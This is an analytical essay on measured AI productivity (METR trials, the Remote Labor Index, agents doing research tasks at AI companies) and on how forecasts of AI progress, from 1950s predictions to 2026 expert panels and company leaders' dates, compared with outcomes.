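Programming should be one of the easiest fields in which to turn AI's test scores into useful work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR with 16 experienced developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers listed 246 real tasks on large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Most of them used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

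The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Outside economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. These errors are a reason to distrust other large self-reported productivity gains, including those of Anthropic's staff.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest why AI didn't help. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. AI slowed them down more on work they knew well, and several said it lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time.

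The result is compatible with METR's own chart, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of about 50 minutes. The tasks took these developers two hours on average, but METR had found that outside contractors take five to 18 times longer than the people who maintain the code. On the chart's scale, the tasks were therefore about ten to 36 hours long, far beyond what the model could reliably do.

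Becker and colleagues also had preliminary results from letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet work alone on tasks from some of the same projects. It often got the core of the code right but left out documentation or important tests, or didn't follow the project's style rules. The people who run the project would send such code back, even though it would pass a grading program that checks only whether it works. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a later study, which similarly found that many of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, would not be good enough for the projects to accept.

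METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports confidence intervals from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase in task time for the first group, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

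METR thinks AI saved more time than the trial found, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks so they wouldn't have to do them without AI. One said they held back tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If a developer has 100 ten-hour tasks, and AI saves 90% of the time on 30 of them and none on the rest, it saves 27% of the total time. But if the developer holds back those 30 tasks, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI.

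So AI almost certainly helped these developers more in late 2025 than at the start of the year, but the trial gives little idea of how much more. This kind of trial also gets harder to run as AI improves, because the people who benefit most are the least willing to give it up.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on complete paid projects from a wider range of occupations, including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis. Its 240 projects come from past work bought from freelancers, and half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's original brief and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work and that work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

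The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, roughly twice the score of the company's earlier Claude Opus 5.5. On the 230 projects used for scoring, successes rose from about six to about 95.

This is strong evidence against the idea that progress is confined to exam questions and tidy programming problems. The evaluators also judge the whole result, so an agent can't succeed just by satisfying a checklist. But Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to people and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Every brief had to contain enough information to finish the job, so the index doesn't test whether an agent can find out what a client wants, as employees often have to.

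The 41.3% success rate also doesn't measure how much of the work, by value, AI can do. The median project cost $200 and the average over $600, so the cheaper half of the projects accounts for at most about a sixth of the total value. An agent that succeeded mainly on cheap projects could score high and still replace little paid work.

A client's decision to use AI also depends on the cost of checking its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $H$, an AI attempt costs $a$, checking it costs $c$, and the AI succeeds with probability $p$. If the client tries AI first and hires the freelancer only when it fails, the expected cost is

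$$a + c + (1-p)H.$$

Trying AI first is cheaper than going straight to the freelancer when $pH$, the AI's success rate times the freelancer's fee, is greater than $a+c$, the cost of the attempt plus the cost of checking it. On a $200 project, a 2.5% success rate makes AI worth trying only if the attempt and the check together cost less than $5. At 41.3%, the limit is about $83. Firms may therefore ignore a system for years while it improves, then adopt it quickly once it passes this point. The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work, which is easier for a logo than for a structural drawing.

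### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of its researchers' two- to four-hour tasks unaided in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

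Naam's 80% horizons are 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam concludes that the best-known forecasts are badly misleading, and finds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks that AI could complete by more than a hundredfold.

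The human times behind these figures may not be comparable. METR timed people who were new to the code. For its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. If those estimates describe OpenAI's own researchers, who know the code well, METR's five- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers applies. Dividing Naam's ratios by it leaves a gap of two to eight times. Naam mentions a difference of up to tenfold and concludes that it isn't enough to explain the gap. That is correct even at the top of METR's range, where the remaining gap would be only about twofold.

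The tasks differ as well. METR removes tasks that turn out to be broken or confusing, but a researcher may give an agent an impossible task without knowing it. Impossible tasks shorten the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With a typical success curve ($\beta=1$ in METR's formula), that cuts the 80% horizon by 75% but the 50% horizon by only 30%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for faulty tasks and tools, but apparently didn't do the same for Google's.

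The figures could overstate or understate agents' progress, depending on which tasks researchers delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. If an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring rises from 20% to 60% of the work, its overall success rate will rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agent. But researchers who come to trust agents may give them harder tasks, which would hide real progress.

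The long horizons are also uncertain, because most of them come from converting scores on a capability index, where an error of five points would double or halve the horizon.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check of Naam's claim that the gap is growing. Treating the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fitting METR's success curve through them gives:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
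|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents became much more likely to finish a long task but remained unreliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain than the 50% figures because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to fit it. If the leading models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon here differs by a factor of about 18, and the difference between contractors and maintainers could account for nearly all of that gap.

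Naam is therefore right that a week-long time horizon does not mean people can leave a model to do a week of work unsupervised. In OpenAI's September data, people also stepped in at least once on more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. But the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios combine several differences, so they are poor evidence that METR's trend has the wrong slope.

Unreliable agents can still be very useful. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The trial with open-source developers is a reason to treat such answers cautiously, but the median OpenAI researcher was also using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

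### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the best-known case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products based on them, and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to limit the pace of change, because people, firms and institutions can adapt only so fast. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, firms also need evidence that a system is safe, and collecting it takes time however capable the system is.

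Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose much more when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. The owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers, and better motors alone wouldn't have sped up that work much.

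Proponents reply that AI able to do whole jobs wouldn't need so much reorganisation. A firm that hires a person doesn't redesign its offices, and an AI system that could join meetings, ask questions and learn the job might fit in just as easily. The difference between nearly all of a job and all of it is very large. If AI does a share $s$ of the work at almost no cost in time, and people do the rest, output per person can rise by a factor of at most

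$$\frac{1}{1-s}.$$

Automating half the work at most doubles output, and automating 90% raises it at most tenfold. The limit disappears only when all the work is automated. Electric motors never came close to doing a factory worker's whole job, so electricity is a weak precedent for AI if AI does the whole job. But Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows how easily an outsider can think AI will do all of a job when it will do only most of it.

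A second reply is that adoption can be quick in AI research, where the company that develops the system is also the first to adopt it. The company needs no regulator's approval to use its own agents, and most of the work is already done on computers. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which also suggests quick adoption. According to thezvi, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

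Other evidence suggests that agents still can't do the hardest parts of research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues describe giving agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after testing them on poor data, and when their own reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. Two cases are very few, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers they were judging. Still, a test with an automatic grader could easily miss these weaknesses of judgment.

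Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although agents had automated parts of it. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless Anthropic was further ahead in using AI for research or the two companies measured different things. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, according to Infobae.

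If AI takes over AI research, the immediate result will be faster growth in capabilities. New drugs will still need clinical trials and new power stations will still need sites, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption will be slow still applies to much of the economy. But they probably underestimate how much improvements in AI could speed up adoption, since more reliable systems need less supervision and more capable ones can do some of the work of installing themselves. Both sides have good evidence for the area they emphasise. Forecasters make a large assumption if they expect hospitals to adopt AI as quickly as AI companies do, and an equally large one if they expect AI companies to adopt it as slowly as factories adopted electricity.

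### Jobs and growth in late 2026

National employment figures so far show little sign of a transformation. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the around 1.7 million people US employers normally lay off or dismiss each month. Goldman also estimates that construction linked to data centres has 319,000 more jobs than its earlier trend implied, so building AI may have created more jobs than companies say they have cut because of it.

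Neither figure measures the full effect. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and they can shrink their workforce by not replacing people who leave, which layoff counts don't include. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. A low unemployment rate is also less reassuring when hiring has stalled, because a shrinking supply of workers can keep unemployment low even if firms want fewer of them.

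The commentator Hanania is puzzled by the lack of disruption, which is easier to understand if adoption and reorganisation take years. But even *AI 2027* expected only limited job losses by late 2026. Both views predicted roughly what happened, so by the reasoning that applied to Ann and Ben, the result should hardly change anyone's mind about which is right. The two views differ much more about the next few years.

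Growth is also far from transformative. No major economy came anywhere near growing by 15% in 2026, the threshold in the survey of superforecasters. Anthropic's revenue of about $65 billion a year is large for a company but equals only about 0.2% of the US economy. Revenue can understate the benefit to customers, so economists also estimate how much AI reduces costs. For a technology that makes existing tasks cheaper, the gain in productivity is roughly

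$$\text{share of the economy's tasks affected} \times \text{average cost saving on them}.$$

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14.4%, raising productivity by 0.66% over the decade. The rise in the Remote Labor Index suggests that the 4.6% figure is now much too low. But even if AI affected 40% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the gain would be 12% over ten years, or a little over 1% a year. That would be a large improvement by the standards of rich countries, but far smaller than fitting the gains of the industrial revolution into a decade.

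To get from there to growth of 15% a year, AI would have to produce new technologies much faster, or replace workers so completely that firms could expand output by adding more computers. Making today's tasks cheaper wouldn't be enough. Acemoglu's calculation mostly leaves out both possibilities, so it can't refute the forecasters who expect them. But those forecasters can't support their growth figures with evidence that AI saves programmers or radiologists some time, because savings of that kind lead to the smaller estimates.

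## How past capability forecasts turned out

Many forecasts of specific AI abilities have passed their target dates, so people can check them without waiting for transformative AI. Researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected AI to advance much faster than it did. Since about 2020, most people who forecast AI test scores have underestimated them, while company leaders have often predicted developments that did not happen by the dates they gave.

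### The early predictions

In the 1950s and 1960s, some of the best-informed people in AI predicted faster progress than the field achieved. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped write one of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess forecast came true after 40 years, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

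People remember these forecasts because they failed so badly, so they may not be typical. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examines a larger sample of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a usable date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates looked much like non-experts', and newer predictions looked much like old ones that had already failed.

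Recent surveys of AI researchers may still fit this pattern. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast for machines that can do every task was 2047, which was 24 years away. In the next survey it was 2042, about 17 years away. Sarma and colleagues consider it an open question whether researchers moved their dates because of real progress or fell back into the old habit. But the medians from 2016 and 2022 were 45 and 37 years away, so researchers haven't been giving the same number of years each time.

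### Milestones in the researcher surveys

Some of the nearer forecasts in the same surveys can now be checked. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers about 32 specific milestones, and Alexander graded their median dates in 2023. The researchers were too early on six milestones, too late on six, and exactly right about professional-level poker (2019) and a high-school history essay (2023).

Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper point out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that AI improved faster than the researchers expected at language and programming, and more slowly at games and robotics. For example, the researchers thought AI would beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020 and fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021. Neither had happened when Alexander graded the forecasts.

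Grace repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers, and their forecasts were much less accurate. All nine of the milestones that Alexander could grade came earlier than the median forecast. An AI system had already beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to be four to ten years away. They also predicted the order poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the tasks they expected first and the tasks AI achieved first. The task they expected soonest was still *Angry Birds*.

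The 2016 forecasts were fairly accurate partly by luck. In both 2016 and 2022, the researchers predicted that moderately hard tasks were about five to ten years away. That was roughly right in 2016, but by 2022 some of those tasks were only months away.

### Forecasting tournaments

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, to run a tournament on AI progress with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the site's combined forecasts were too low for benchmark scores and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that error. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out,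 so the forecasts showed no bias across all the questions together.

This would fit the view that AI improves faster on tests than in the world, but Prieto doubts that all the measures are relevant. Some questions about computing power concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations rather than train AI. The number of papers posted over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on progress. Most of the questions also came due before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

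The forecasts were only a little better than guessing. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, higher is better, and a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's numerical questions. When a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. The true value fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

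Metaculus users also repeatedly changed their forecasts for more general AI. On one popular question, they predict when a system will pass a group of tests that includes a Turing test, the SAT exam and a video game. According to Alexander, the forecast started at 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3 and then rose. It dropped steeply in April 2022, when Google published results for its language model PaLM, although those results mostly confirmed that scaling laws held, as many forecasters already expected. The forecast hardly moved after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which surprised almost everyone else.

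Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ran a contest in mid-2021 with superforecasters at the company Hypermind. They expected the best score on MMLU to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it rose to 68%. On MATH, a set of contest problems for strong high-school students, they expected about 13% and thought anything above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%.

Extrapolating a trend line wouldn't have helped the superforecasters predict progress on MATH. The best score in January 2021 was about 7%, and scores had been rising so slowly with model size that the benchmark's creators thought bigger models alone wouldn't bring much progress. Steinhardt's forecast was even lower than the superforecasters'. He did much better the following year, when the scores for July 2023 fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

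The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a much larger exercise. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. Four were about AI tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

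| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters gave the outcome a lower probability than the experts did on all four questions. By the reasoning that applied to Ann and Ben, the result on a typical question favours the experts by a little under 3 to 1, and the four results together would favour them by about 65 to 1 if the questions were independent. But better language models affected all four, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

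Both groups expected too much from green technology in the same tournament, so the low probabilities didn't come from a general pessimism about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. This is weaker evidence for trend lines than it seems, because many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, whereas MATH scores changed quickly between 2021 and 2022.

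The tournament's experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, which already looks too low. In 2023 Cotra thought a run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025, and companies have since spent more than that on one. A reader of her post looked up the tournament's data and found that the experts had started with much higher figures than the superforecasters, then lowered them after discussion.

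### The AI Digest survey

A group of enthusiasts did considerably better on test scores for 2025. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict where AI would be a year later, and 421 of them answered. Epoch AI describes the typical respondent as early in a career in AI and worried about catastrophe. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the five benchmarks:

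| Benchmark | Best score around the end of 2024 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents' largest error was on Cybench, where their median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench, respondents expected AI to improve slightly faster than it did.

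The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast may partly reflect when people responded. The record was 2% when AI Digest released the survey, but OpenAI's announcement of o3 that December raised it to 24%, so anyone who answered afterwards had a much better starting point. Cotra submitted her forecasts a week before the announcement. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she says that she expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She still came third out of the 421 respondents, so a well-informed person could easily overestimate AI progress in 2025.

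People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and those who expected them later predicted the 2025 benchmark results about equally well. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The results therefore did little to settle which group was right about the longer term.

The respondents were less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. About half of this error, on a logarithmic scale, came from the organisers' baseline of $4.7 billion, which used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth. Respondents expected revenue to grow about 3.4-fold from the baseline, but it grew about 4.8-fold from the correct total.

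They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did. They gave 60% and 65% chances to smaller increases in the ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously, and both happened. A fourth forecast, about persuasion, can't be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

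### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the 2050 date for AGI, surveys 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). When the panel first answered questions about FrontierMath in mid-2025, the best AI score was 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. AI reached 94% in September 2026.

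The panel made a similar error about programming. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems in the LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The panel was still much too cautious, though only by a few problems.

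Todd also belongs to the panel. In March 2025 he had argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and in October 2026 he graded his own forecasts along with other people's. He had forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, which was more optimistic than most. AI passed the first figure by the end of 2025, when the record was 40%, and came close to the second more than three years early. (The panel's questions covered the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so the 2026 figure is presumably Todd's interpolation.)

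He gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he wasn't sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal amounts of progress. Suppose that a model's odds of solving a problem double every six months, starting from a score of 2%:

| Months | Adding two points each time | Doubling the odds each time |
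|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 6 | 4% | 4% |
| 12 | 6% | 8% |
| 18 | 8% | 14% |
| 24 | 10% | 25% |
| 30 | 12% | 40% |
| 36 | 14% | 57% |

The two methods are hard to tell apart in the first year, which is when people usually have to make forecasts about a new benchmark. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. For example, he expected the record 80% time horizon to reach six hours by the end of 2026, while most of the panel expected about three hours, which AI had already reached by the spring.

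Revenue also grew faster than most people expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Todd may have forecast too much growth, since his median for the leading companies' revenue at the end of the year was $225 billion. Most forecasters also expected workers to use AI for about 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

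Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This was an easier forecast, because it only required things to stay roughly as they were. It still matters for judging the record, because someone who had correctly forecast 94% on FrontierMath could easily have gone on to predict an economic upheaval.

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI. This is clearly true of the panel's forecasts of test scores, but most of the large errors were in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. The panel's forecasts about driverless taxis, electricity use and drugs discovered with AI don't resolve until 2027 or later. Todd's conclusion fits the AI Digest survey less well, because its respondents were close to the truth on several benchmarks and slightly too optimistic on one.

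### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest error was about original mathematics. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems since the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000. In September 2026, about 28 years before the median date, OpenAI published an AI solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd says that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

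Researchers had been just as cautious about less famous results. Their median date for AI proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. Even Cotra, who usually expects fast progress, wrote in January 2026 that AI probably wouldn't be able to write a publishable paper of this kind from scratch by the end of the year. That prediction was wrong, but it was one of five she listed, and she expected to be wrong about one of them, so this miss alone doesn't make her badly calibrated.

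The expert panel had considered the Millennium problems only a year before OpenAI published its solution. In August and September 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some experts who gave low probabilities argued that these problems need deep new concepts, which they thought current AI systems couldn't produce. They didn't regard olympiad medals as much evidence, because olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques.

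Many of them also relied on the historical rate of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrived at random at that rate, the chance of another would have been about 9% by the end of 2027 and about 19% by the end of 2030. The panel's median forecasts for those dates were almost the same. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that many experts started from how quickly people had solved the problems and gave little weight to how quickly AI was improving.

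Some of the panelists' caution came from the prize rules. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, and several panelists thought this made a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 almost impossible, so their low probabilities for those dates don't show that they expected AI to fail to find a solution. But the wait can't explain much of the 40% chance that the median expert gave to no solution by 2040.

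A few people did much better. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Hassabis said in January 2025 that DeepMind was working with mathematicians on a Millennium problem and might need only another 12 to 18 months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and his estimate was only a few months early, although it was OpenAI that solved it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a similarly bold prediction about AI and mathematics in July 2025, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". A month earlier, the president of the Clay Institute had said that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He says he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

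### Company leaders' dates

Hassabis's forecast was unusually accurate for a company leader's. In March 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within about a year. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the autumn of 2025, concludes that the 90% forecast hadn't come true by its deadline, though the situation was somewhat complicated. AI was probably writing more than half of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to the company's projects. But employees said it made them only 20–40% faster, so even a correct forecast of AI's share of code would have been a poor guide to its usefulness.

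Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be Tearing Through the Business World* (2026) says the forecast that AI would write 90% of code "failed utterly", and cites studies in which AI slowed programmers down. Those studies measured how long the work took, not how much of the code AI wrote, so they don't show whether the forecast was right. The article's criticism of Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, is better supported. In April 2025 he predicted that within a year companies would have AI employees with their own memories, roles and passwords. A year later, businesses were using agents, but not in the way he had described.

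Todd found that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually happened in six to 18 months. He considers this only slightly too optimistic, which is fair for a six-month forecast. But if leaders' longer forecasts are wrong by the same proportion, something they expect in two years could take six, which would be a serious error for anyone planning around it.

The deadline for the most important of these forecasts has not quite arrived. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. The Redwood Research post sets a deadline of July 2027 for the forecast and a minimum test that AI can do virtually all AI research without human help. Its writer put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027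 at about 6%.

The post works backwards from March 2027 to what AI should be able to do at earlier dates, which makes the forecast easier to check before then. By September 2026, AI would have to succeed at most of the engineering tasks that take a person at an AI company many months. OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks that October. The companies and tasks differ, but the gap is so large that the forecast is very probably wrong unless progress speeds up enormously within a few months.

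Anthropic expected too much, but one of the more careful critics of its forecast underestimated progress. The sceptical forecast in the post extended METR's trend to time horizons of 16 hours at a 50% success rate and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos passed both in the spring.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website that tracks prominent predictions, counts one success among the five forecasts it considers settled. The failures include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce that year. The success was a gold medal for AI at the 2025 mathematical olympiad, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't show how often company leaders are right.

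In *Promises are cheap*, Marcus argues that leaders make such promises because they face no consequences for being wrong and excitement raises the value of their companies. This is a good reason to discount the dates they predict, and it would explain why most of their errors are in the same direction. It's less useful for judging any particular claim. In the same essay, Marcus answers a promise from Microsoft's head of AI by noting that AI could do only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Within a year, the best score had risen to 41.3%.

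Wolfe (2026), in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True*, quotes Altman as saying that forecasts like his had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its effects on society and the economy. "Roughly right" is generous, given his forecast about agents in 2025, but the technology forecasts were more accurate than the social and economic ones. Wolfe suggests that leaders may also have softened their warnings about jobs because they no longer want to alarm people, or because they were exaggerating in the first place.

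### The State of AI predictions

Company leaders seldom grade their old forecasts, but the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded its own since 2019. Each edition ends with up to ten predictions for the next 12 months, which the following edition grades. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those partly right. The latest set had the worst record on full hits, with two hits, five partly right and three misses.

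These figures can't show whether the team is well calibrated, because it doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions. A 48% success rate would indicate excellent calibration if the team had thought each prediction about 50% likely, but poor calibration if it had been 80% sure of each. The team also grades its own predictions, although it publishes a reason for every grade. It deliberately picks unusual events, so its success rate shouldn't be compared with that of a coin flip.

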